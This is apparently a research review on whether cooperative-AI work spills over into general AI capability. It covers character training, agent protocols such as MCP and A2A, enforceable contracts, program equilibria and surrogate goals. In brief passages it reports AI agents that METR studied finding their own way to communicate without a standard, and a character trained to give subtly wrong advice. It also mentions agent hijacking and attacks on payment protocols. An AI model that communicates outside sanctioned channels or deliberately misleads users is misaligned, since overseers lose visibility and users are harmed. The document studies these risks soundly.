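Researchers have to test a model on unrelated subjects before and after training a disposition to find out whether the training also changes general ability. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training*, although they didn't test cooperation in games. They gave small models one of 11 characters, each based on about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in character, and training steered the small model towards those answers and away from its own usual ones. The small model then wrote about its character and talked to itself, and trained on 12,000 of the resulting texts. The character closest to a cooperative disposition was "loving", a gentle assistant that cares about all living beings. The table shows scores before and after training this character, in percent.

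| Model | MMLU (knowledge) | WinoGrande (common sense) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 65.3 | 72.6 → 71.6 | 61.2 → 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 → 74.4 | 59.5 → 70.0 | 61.3 → 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 → 59.2 | 61.2 → 64.6 | 55.0 → 56.6 |

The averages moved by less than 2 points, and not always in the same direction. The large exception is Qwen's gain of 10.5 points on WinoGrande, which Maiya and colleagues don't discuss. A deliberately malicious character raised the same score by nearly 8 points, so the cause can't be kindness and is probably something in the shared training recipe.

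These tests partly measure willingness, so a model that becomes less willing to give its best answer will look less capable. The malicious character lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9, and Maiya and colleagues think this is because its instructions encouraged subtly wrong advice.

They also caution that their models were small and that they didn't test programming or long tasks. The flat scores may even result from their training method, LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small set of adjustments. Hsing's and Piche's groups used it too. A company that taught a disposition by retraining all of a model's parameters might see larger changes in ability, in either direction.

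### Dispositions outside the training game

An agent that puts a fixed weight *w* on its partner's payoff can cooperate in one game and defect in another. In an ordinary round of the Red-Black Game, cooperating always lowers a team's score by 3 and raises the other team's by 9, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above 1/3, whatever the other team does. An agent with *w* = 0.5 always cooperates in those rounds, but it defects against cooperators in the standard prisoner's dilemma. A high score in one game therefore doesn't show that the agent will cooperate when doing so requires a greater sacrifice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that models without special training often failed to behave morally even in explicitly moral situations, particularly when doing so reduced their own payoffs.

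Hsing and colleagues report the most impressive transfer. They put their trained model into Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and trade sugar and spice to survive. All the agents had instructions to be exploitative. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and 85% of the agents lived to old age, compared with 21.6% and 13% for the unmodified model. Sugarscape differs a good deal from the game used in training, so the model had learned more than a preference for one move. But the trained agents dealt only with one another, so the result doesn't show how they would fare among agents that exploit others.

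Other evidence suggests that willingness to cooperate may not be a single trait. Affonso found that models which cooperated about 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma demanded at least as large a share in bargaining as less cooperative models did. Training a model on the prisoner's dilemma might therefore do little to improve how it negotiates contracts.

Later training can also weaken a disposition, as it did when ordinary reinforcement learning made Piche and colleagues' models selfish. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given the Center on Long-Term Risk a grant to test whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could make cooperation more durable by choosing that data carefully, probably without changing how capable the model becomes.

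### What companies would want

A more pleasant agent may sell better. According to Maiya and colleagues, leading AI companies already train character partly to make their assistants more engaging, and an assistant's character affects how intelligent it seems, sometimes more than its accuracy does. Extra sales pay for research and computing power that raise general capability, though the sales themselves aren't capabilities spillover. But because companies already do this work, a grant for making assistants kinder to their users would change little.

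Companies have less reason to make an agent care about the other side. If a purchasing agent pays a dollar more, the supplier gains a dollar, so no purchasing department would want an agent with *w* = 1, because it wouldn't care what price it pays. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, similarly warns that methods for making models more prosocial depend on well-meaning users or developers choosing to use them, and may not keep working under real incentives and as capabilities rise.

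Agents that return help are easier to sell because they also serve their owners. In Trust-and-Split, an owner who switches from a selfish agent to an Advantage Alignment agent loses 1.3 points per round when the other side is selfish (26.2 against 27.5), but gains 11.6 when the other side also uses Advantage Alignment (41.6 against 30.0). The switch therefore benefits the owner on average once about one partner in ten has made it. An agent trained on the sum of payoffs earns its owner less than an Advantage Alignment agent does, both when the other side is selfish (17.5 against 26.2) and when it uses Advantage Alignment (37.1 against 41.6). These figures come from one 7B model in one game, but they suggest that companies would adopt agents that cooperate conditionally, which requires being able to tell who is cooperating.

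## Can cooperation be built into protocols and infrastructure outside the models?

An agent doesn't have to be good at judging its partners if it has a reliable record of how each of them has behaved. Keeping such a record doesn't require changing the model.

In the earlier example, where half of the partners are reciprocators and half are exploiters, an agent with no skill at judging partners could average 1.925 per round by consulting a record that is right with probability *q* = 0.95.

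The record also changes which partners do well. An exploiter earns 5 per round if the agent trusts it and 1 if not, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. A reciprocator earns 3 or 1, for an average of 1 + 2*q*. When *q* is above 2/3, the reciprocator earns more. At *q* = 95%, it averages 2.9 and the exploiter 1.2.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. The term excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs in order to run. They compare agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve road safety by changing the road rather than training the drivers. They say its functions are to attribute actions to someone, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

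### How infrastructure removes obstacles to cooperation

A record of past behaviour is of little use if a cheat can return under a new name. Identity binding prevents this by linking an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when someone needs redress. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can link it to any sub-agents it creates, so that splitting up a harmful task doesn't hide who started it.

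Certification helps with facts that a partner can't check for itself. Two companies may both gain from sharing confidential data, but neither will share if the other's agent might keep it. A certificate stating that the agent follows a protocol for deleting the data could make the deal possible. However, a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than other sites.

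Shared communication protocols also help agents reach one another, and commitment devices help them make promises that others believe. One such device is the assurance contract, which takes people's money for a project only if enough others pledge too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. Agents can write similar agreements as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and the other side can read the program before relying on it. But if the agreement depends on an event outside the blockchain, such as a builder finishing a house, the program needs a reliable source to report it.

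Other tools make owners and service operators more willing to let agents act. Oversight layers let a person, or a trusted automated system, review and reject an agent's actions. Agent channels separate agents' traffic from other traffic, so a service can block agents during an attack without blocking people.

Some tools deal with what happens after cooperation fails. Incident reports warn others about a harmful agent, and rollbacks undo its actions. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is reversed if an independent party finds that one agent had hijacked the other.

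Rollbacks can replace judgement altogether. Suppose that in the example above, a rollback always restores the 1 per round that the agent would have earned by distrusting an exploiter. An agent that trusts everyone then averages 2, while one that judges its partners averages 1 + *q*, which is at most 2. Real rollbacks are less reliable, and some harm is irreversible. Chan and colleagues also warn that users may stop monitoring their agents if someone else will fix the mistakes.

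### A penalty for defection

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts between reinforcement learning agents that care only about their own rewards. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers rewards between agents depending on their actions. The transfers always add up to zero. Any agent can veto the contract. If they all accept, they can still take any action, but the contract changes what each action earns.

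In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a contract can make a defector pay its partner an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel. When Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − *t* by defecting, so cooperating is better if *t* is above 2. When Column defects, Row earns *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if *t* is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever Column does.

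| Payment *t* | Column cooperates: Row cooperates / defects | Column defects: Row cooperates / defects | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Both defect |
| 1.5 | 3 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 1 | One defects and one cooperates |
| 2.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1 | Both cooperate |

If the penalty is too small, one player still exploits the other, though less profitably. Christoffersen and colleagues used a payment of 1.5 because a player gains only 1 by defecting in their version of the game.

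Selfish players have good reason to sign the contract, since they earn 3 each with it and 1 each without it. They don't need to care about each other or reason any better, because the contract makes cooperation the most profitable choice. A voluntary gift doesn't have this effect, because a selfish Row has no reason to send it once Column has cooperated.

The penalty has to be larger if defection sometimes goes unnoticed. If defection is detected with probability *d*, the expected penalty is *d* × *t*, so *t* has to be above 2/*d*. At *d* = 0.8, a penalty above 2.5 is enough. At *d* = 0.25, it has to be above 8, which is more than a player can earn in the game, so the players would have to leave a deposit with a third party. Contracts therefore depend on attribution, because nobody can collect a penalty from an agent they can't trace.

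Christoffersen and colleagues also proved a general result for games in which all agents can see the full state of play. If one agent proposes the contract, and the available contracts are flexible enough, every equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. The result covers only equilibria in which no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Selfish agents all eat apples and leave the cleaning to others. Under a contract, the apple-eaters pay an agent for each piece of rubbish it removes. The selfish agents and the agents with contracts used neural networks of the same small size, so network size can't explain the difference in their results.

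In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size, while selfish agents and agents that could only give gifts did far worse. In the larger versions of Cleanup, a standard learning algorithm struggled to find good contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training agents under random contracts and then letting them choose one. Selfish agents did best only in Harvest with two agents, where apples were plentiful enough that there was hardly a dilemma.

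The theorem guarantees a high total but not a fair division. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row could demand a signing fee of just under 2. Row would then get almost 5 and Column slightly more than 1, which is still enough for Column to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues note that limits on such transfers could make the result fairer, possibly at the expense of the total. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee fails. Their experiments assumed perfect enforcement, and they designed the contracts by hand for each game.

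### The same language models with and without contracts

*CoopEval* provides the clearest evidence that such rules also work for language models. It tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

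| Rule added to the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past moves and their partners' moves | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past moves only | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments between players | 80% |

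The models' parameters were the same in every row, so the rules raised cooperation without any gain in general capability. This is the strongest case against the critics' claim that work on cooperation leaves the balance between cooperative and general ability unchanged. A longer record isn't always better, since the models cooperated less when they also saw their partners' earlier partners.

General ability still affected how much each model gained. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45%. Averages above 100% are possible because contracts move payoffs between players. With a mediator, GPT-4o reached only 24%. In both settings, the models proposed the contracts or mediators themselves and then voted on them, which weaker models may find difficult.

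Competition also strengthened cooperation under some rules. When the experimenters simulated users switching to the highest-earning models, payoffs rose to nearly 100% with repeated rounds, mediators or contracts. Without any added rule, the same competition drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. Even with the added rules, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because no player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

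How a contract is written affects how much general ability it needs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models crossed a board on which they often needed each other's coloured chips. In some versions, a program carried out the agreed transfers. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a large model decided at each turn whether it covered a move.

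Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did. Building the program requires no advance in AI, but the easiest way to improve the model that interprets the contracts is to use a more capable one.

### The standards in use in 2026

The most widely used standards mainly help agents connect. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to give agents a common way to find and use tools and data. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that MCP has more than 1,000 community integrations. MCP can describe what a tool does and how to use it, but *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that a particular use is authorised or safe.

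Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 with more than 50 partners and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), an agent finds another by reading its "Agent Card", a file that lists its identity and skills. Each agent's operator writes its card, and signing is optional, so a dishonest operator can claim almost anything. Agents can negotiate over A2A, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define negotiation or conflict resolution.

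Payment standards go further towards accountability. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed "mandates" as proof that a user authorised a purchase, which helps if a buyer later denies placing the order. AP2 relies on A2A for messages and MCP for tools, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) warns that weaknesses in either can spread to it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined four payment protocols, including AP2, and found working attacks, which were reported to the developers.

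Standards for agent identity are less settled. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities, ratings from others, and independent checks. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), A2A has no standard way to show who gave an agent its authority and which other agents it passed through. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing a harmful agent to its owner as a new research problem. Its method hides distinctive text in what the agent reads, so that the company running the agent can search for it. The method worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection.

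Kang and Diponegoro checked five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004, for features that a group of agents would need to govern itself. None had rules for voting, recording minority views or referring a decision to a person. A2A allows extensions that could add these features, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed any. They counted only what the specifications define, so companies may have built such features on top of the protocols.

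### Capacity and accountability

None of this infrastructure makes a model reason better, so a test of the model alone would show no spillover. But people use models together with other software, which can raise the performance of the whole system. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 57.5% on a test of tool-using agents with one harness, the program that runs the agent, and 63.0% with another, though a harness isn't agent infrastructure as Chan and colleagues define it.

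MCP has a more direct effect on what agents can do. Connecting 10 models to 200 tools could take 2,000 adapters, but a common protocol reduces that to about 210 pieces of software, one for each model and each tool. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that MCP makes new capabilities easier to add. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes how MCP and A2A could help agents run experiments across several institutions. The spillover here is at the level of the system, because an agent that can operate laboratory instruments, search databases and pass work to specialists is more capable at many unrelated tasks even if its model hasn't changed.

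Accountability measures such as penalty clauses and agent IDs don't help an agent write code, but they can speed up deployment because people are more willing to deal with agents when they can get redress. Chan and colleagues expect accountability to reduce barriers to adoption, and compare its effect to that of secure web connections, which made online shopping possible.

Better accountability can therefore raise or lower total harm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each cause five incidents a year. Better accountability cuts this to one incident each, but also leads the company to run 10,000 agents. Total incidents rise from 5,000 to 10,000, although the company also gets ten times as much useful work. Someone who shares Critch's worry about fleets of interacting machines would count the extra deployment as a drawback.

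Connecting agents can also create abilities that none of them has alone. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that can't be attributed to any one member. Refusing to build communication standards is unlikely to prevent this, since the OpenAI agents that METR investigated found a way to communicate without a standard.

Some accountability tools can also slow the use or development of AI. Agents could refuse to deal with others that lack certain safeguards, and a service could close its agent channel. Chan and colleagues imagine that future agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same.

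The table gives a rough judgement of how the main types of infrastructure compare.

| Infrastructure | New abilities for agents | Added accountability | Would companies build it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools (MCP) | Large | Small | Yes, and they have |
| Messages between agents (A2A) | Moderate to large | Small | Yes, and they have |
| Payments (AP2) | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, since merchants need proof of authorisation |
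| Enforceable contracts | Small, apart from making new deals possible | Large | Partly; simple deals are profitable to support |
| Identity and certification | Small | Large | Partly; platforms want to stop fraud |
| Incident reports and rollbacks | Very small | Large | Less likely |

A funder of cooperative AI has little reason to pay for tool access or basic messaging, which add the most capability and which large companies already support. Incident reports and rollbacks are a better use of its money. Chan and colleagues point out that reports can damage a company's reputation and that merchants may resist rollbacks, which make sales less predictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

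Standards are hard to change once everyone uses them. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between internet networks, lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims. A2A's optional signatures leave a similar gap, which would probably be easier to close now than after millions of agents depend on unsigned cards.

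## Does game-theoretic and conceptual research add to general capabilities?

Infrastructure such as contracts can make agents cooperate without changing the models. Theorists try to work out in advance which rules and commitments would do this, mainly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They mostly produce definitions and proofs, which seem less likely than any kind of training to make models more capable.

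### Replacing a war with an argument

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change safe if it is certain to leave nobody worse off, even when nobody can predict how the game would have gone without it.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

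| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives will arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3.

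The countries could agree that both will refrain, which gives each a payoff of 1. But if Aliceland expects Bobbesia to back down, it expects a payoff of 2 and will reject the deal. Bobbesia may likewise expect Aliceland to back down, and there is no accepted theory for deciding which of them is right.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution doesn't require the countries to settle it. Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. For example, a country could cut its representative's pay by as much as a war would have. The representatives then face the same choice and rewards as before, but the countries' payoffs are different.

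| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 in the first. If each representative demands the desert with probability *p*, independently of the other, each country gains 4*p*² on average. This gain is 0.25 when *p* is one quarter and 1 when *p* is one half. The countries can see that the change is worth making without knowing *p*.

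Each instruction must take effect only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The guarantee also assumes that the representatives ignore options that are worse than an alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

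The second assumption is more doubtful. A representative who remembers that a clash no longer means war might make more demands. The countries would still earn a total of 2 in every case, but if only Aliceland's representative became bolder, Bobbesia could get 0 instead of 1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players make payments as well. They use a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If they crash, each gets −9. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree to choose symbolic moves, which then determine what they actually do and pay. Their agreement moves every payoff halfway to 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 5 stays the same. Because all the payoffs change by the same formula, the players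 have no reason to play differently.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents can also cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without outside enforcement if each can read the other's code. Each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program.

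The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, if Row submits this program, Column earns 3 by submitting the same one and at most 1 by submitting any other, because Row's program then defects.

This solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program will defect against its own copy if someone adds an irrelevant comment to the copy's code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) adds that AI systems from different developers may unavoidably have very different code.

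A sturdier program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 100 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. A player who always defects against this program earns 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

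Other programs, such as DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate only if they find a proof, within a fixed length limit, that their opponent will cooperate with them. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which implies that if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", it can prove the statement itself. A proof that two DupocBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists and both programs find it.

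The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot sounds friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, but two CupodBots with enough room to search for proofs defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) concluded in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the outcomes of even single games between such programs remain counterintuitive and poorly understood.

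### Problems that more intelligence doesn't solve

These results are theorems about outcomes, not methods for training models. The copying program needs no intelligence, and the countries' instructions don't tell the representatives how to negotiate. A developer who read the proofs would learn which agreements are possible, but nothing about how to make a model better at mathematics or coding.

Some of the problems that theorists study would persist even if every agent became more capable. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own quality is the lower of the two, or 2 if they are equal. If both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. The other agent then does better by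 choosing 5. The same reasoning leads both down to 0, where each earns 2. Learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff also typically end up at 0.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing vast suffering, studies a related problem called incompatible commitments. Two agents may be intelligent and faithful to their owners but still commit themselves to demands that can't both be met. Surrogate goals, the idea behind the desert example, originated at the Center.

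Its researchers co-wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021), which shows how this can happen between agents that each follow a reasonable principle. Suppose one deal pays two companies 5 and 2, while another pays them 3 each. An agent trained to maximise the total will insist on the first deal, and one trained to favour equality will insist on the second. If neither gives way, both get nothing.

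Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately with methods known to produce cooperation, then paired them. The agents generally cooperated in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both followed the same principle and much worse when they followed different ones.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles and a rule for switching between them. Bargaining failed only when the two sets had no principle in common. But an agent that accepts several principles will follow whichever of them its partner insists on, so flexibility makes it easier to exploit.

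This work turned theory into a learning algorithm with almost no risk of spillover into general capabilities, because the agents were lookup tables and small neural networks and the researchers wrote the switching rule by hand. General progress in AI may not solve the problem either, since two highly capable agents can still disagree about which deal is fair.

### From theorems to training methods

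Game theory has nevertheless contributed to training methods before. Regret minimisation, the poker method mentioned earlier, is a way of approaching an equilibrium. Theory also helps explain why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that any equilibrium strategy in such a game is as good as any other, so an agent can look for one by playing against itself, regardless of which one an unfamiliar opponent has found. SPIRAL later used self-play to improve language models' performance in mathematics.

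Opponent shaping began as an attempt to stop self-interested learners from defecting against each other. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA, an algorithm that makes an agent account for how its moves affect what its opponent learns. Piche and colleagues later applied a successor, Advantage Alignment, to language models. The most general product of this research was probably Piche and colleagues' technique of replaying games, not a theorem about cooperation.

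Theory about zero-sum games may also be easier to apply to general training than theory about cooperation. Better methods for winning games are useful wherever a model can learn from winning and losing, while a method for choosing between two fair deals is useful only when there is another party to deal with, which is usually not the case in mathematics problems or coding tasks.

Work on programs that prove things about each other is a possible exception. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) expressed the theory of such programs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They expect more realistic games to need automated proof search, and mention that checked proofs could serve as rewards for training AI systems to prove theorems. Skill at proving theorems would be useful far beyond cooperation.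 But Lean can check proofs in any branch of mathematics, so developers who want such rewards don't need proofs about these programs.

Language models can also play these games directly, as they do in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Playing well requires reading and writing programs, so training on these games would probably improve a model's coding. The spillover would then come from the training environment, as it could with any benchmark.

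Critch judged theory slightly more favourably than multi-agent reinforcement learning. He gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 out of 10 for educational value. This area covers decision theory, game theory and the study of agents with limited reasoning power. Its educational score was the highest of his ten areas because he thought it did most to help people question mistaken assumptions about how to prevent catastrophes. Conitzer's group was one of three that produced most of the work he recommended.

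He argues that the area matters because society will probably create and run enormous numbers of AI agents. To be 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. That requires a very good understanding of how agents make decisions.

He gave the low score because he considered the results "potentially misusable". Advertisers who understood human decisions extremely well might gain too much control over public opinion, and someone might build a powerful decision-making system that threatens human existence. He didn't think researchers need to be especially secretive, because fundamental theory is hard to communicate even when people try. He advised researchers to apply their results to areas such as interpretability, fairness and methods for group decisions, and doubted that it would be good to use them to speed up machine learning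 in general.

Critch also expected agent foundations to remain neglected. He scored its neglect at 8 out of 10 for 2020 and forecast 7 for 2030, compared with 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning. If he was right, the argument that others will do the work anyway is weak here, and both a theorist's result and any spillover from it are more likely to make a difference.

Conitzer and Oesterheld want to go beyond theorems. They point out that program equilibrium leaves the reasoning to the people who choose the programs, and they would like a learning system that discovers such programs by itself. Such a system might be better at reasoning about code and other agents, so their agenda could start to add to general capabilities at that stage.

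### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) applied a theoretical idea to language models and tested for side effects. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it would mind the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

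The plan fails if Alice doesn't believe that the agent cares about burned money. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats, but that would change how the agent handles real threats even if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly harmless one, and tried to make models respond to both in the same way. They compared four methods:

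- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model to give its usual response to a real threat when it faced the harmless version.
- **Three steps:** the model decided whether a scenario contained a harmless threat, rewrote it as the real one, and then responded to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
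- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations address the doubtful assumption in the desert example. A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, because its user won't get hurt. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision sees only the real threat.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method did about equally well at making the model respond to harmless threats as it would to real ones, and both did much better than a simple prompt. The researchers also ran tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, MMLU and the HumanEval programming tasks. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and prompting had strong undesirable ones on some tests and models. When a model using a three-step method detects no harmless threat, it answers as it would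 without the surrogate goal, so the method can hardly raise or lower its general ability.

This is good evidence that developers can build at least one theoretical idea into a language model with very little spillover. But the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. An agent that could write back to Alice or call the police would need further steps to turn its response to the imagined threat into a suitable response to the real situation.

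### What theorists give up

A theorem that nobody builds into a system causes no spillover, but it doesn't improve cooperation either. Researchers who keep to theory also wait longer to find out whether they are on the right track. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the answers to several questions that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open four years earlier, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. An engineer can usually find out what two programs do by running them, but these two search for proofs, and searching through every proof up to a great length could take far too long.

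Theorists can get some faster feedback from simulations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated games at random and counted how often a safe Pareto improvement existed. Improvements were much more common and larger with their new methods, especially payments, than with earlier ones. This is a sensible test of how widely the theory applies, although random games may not resemble the disputes agents will have.

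A more serious doubt is whether the theory applies to language models. Most of it assumes that the players know the payoffs, while two negotiating agents usually have only a conversation and some documents. Program equilibrium also assumes that each side can read the other's program, but reading a language model's billions of parameters would not let an opponent prove what the model will do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses part of this problem by studying safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the other side can verify afterwards.

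Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other, such as one that can question its opponent but can't see inside it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. Companies might therefore get some of the benefit by letting agents test one another, without publishing their models.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges these limits. In an overview of its research, it wrote that one of its own algorithms had little real-world applicability and that nobody yet understood surrogate goals well enough to be confident that they were promising.

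The overview also considers whether people should leave bargaining theory to more capable AI systems, which could presumably do it better and faster. The Center agrees that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but gives several reasons for starting now. The first powerful systems might be misaligned, in which case nobody could trust their help. If they are aligned, they will have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors, and competition may leave them little time to work out how to do this.

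## How can a cooperation project's spillover be assessed in advance?

Funders have to decide on a proposal before the research is done. The existing aids for assessing its spillover are a questionnaire for researchers and funders' published criteria.

### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika call their questionnaire an X-Risk Sheet, after "existential risk", meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Researchers fill it in about their own papers. It has 15 questions, and six of them concern the balance between safety and general capabilities:

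1. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
2. How might the work speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
3. Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
4. Does it help with any of a long list of general goals, which includes reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and models' access to the internet?
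5. In people, does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in question?
6. Does the safety gain come along with other advances in AI, or as a result of them?

The first two questions need written answers, and the rest are tick boxes. A tick is evidence against the project, but not decisive. A separate box covers whether the approach greatly reduces general ability or economic usefulness. If so, companies will probably not adopt it unless regulation forces them to, so it would hardly speed up their progress, but it wouldn't make their agents more cooperative either.

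Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure how much a method improves both its safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as Atari scores or accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at it, so a team could raise its anomaly detection score just by building a better classifier. But some methods raise the score without making the classifier more accurate. A cooperation team could run the two-copy test described earlier on a small model before asking for money to train a large one.

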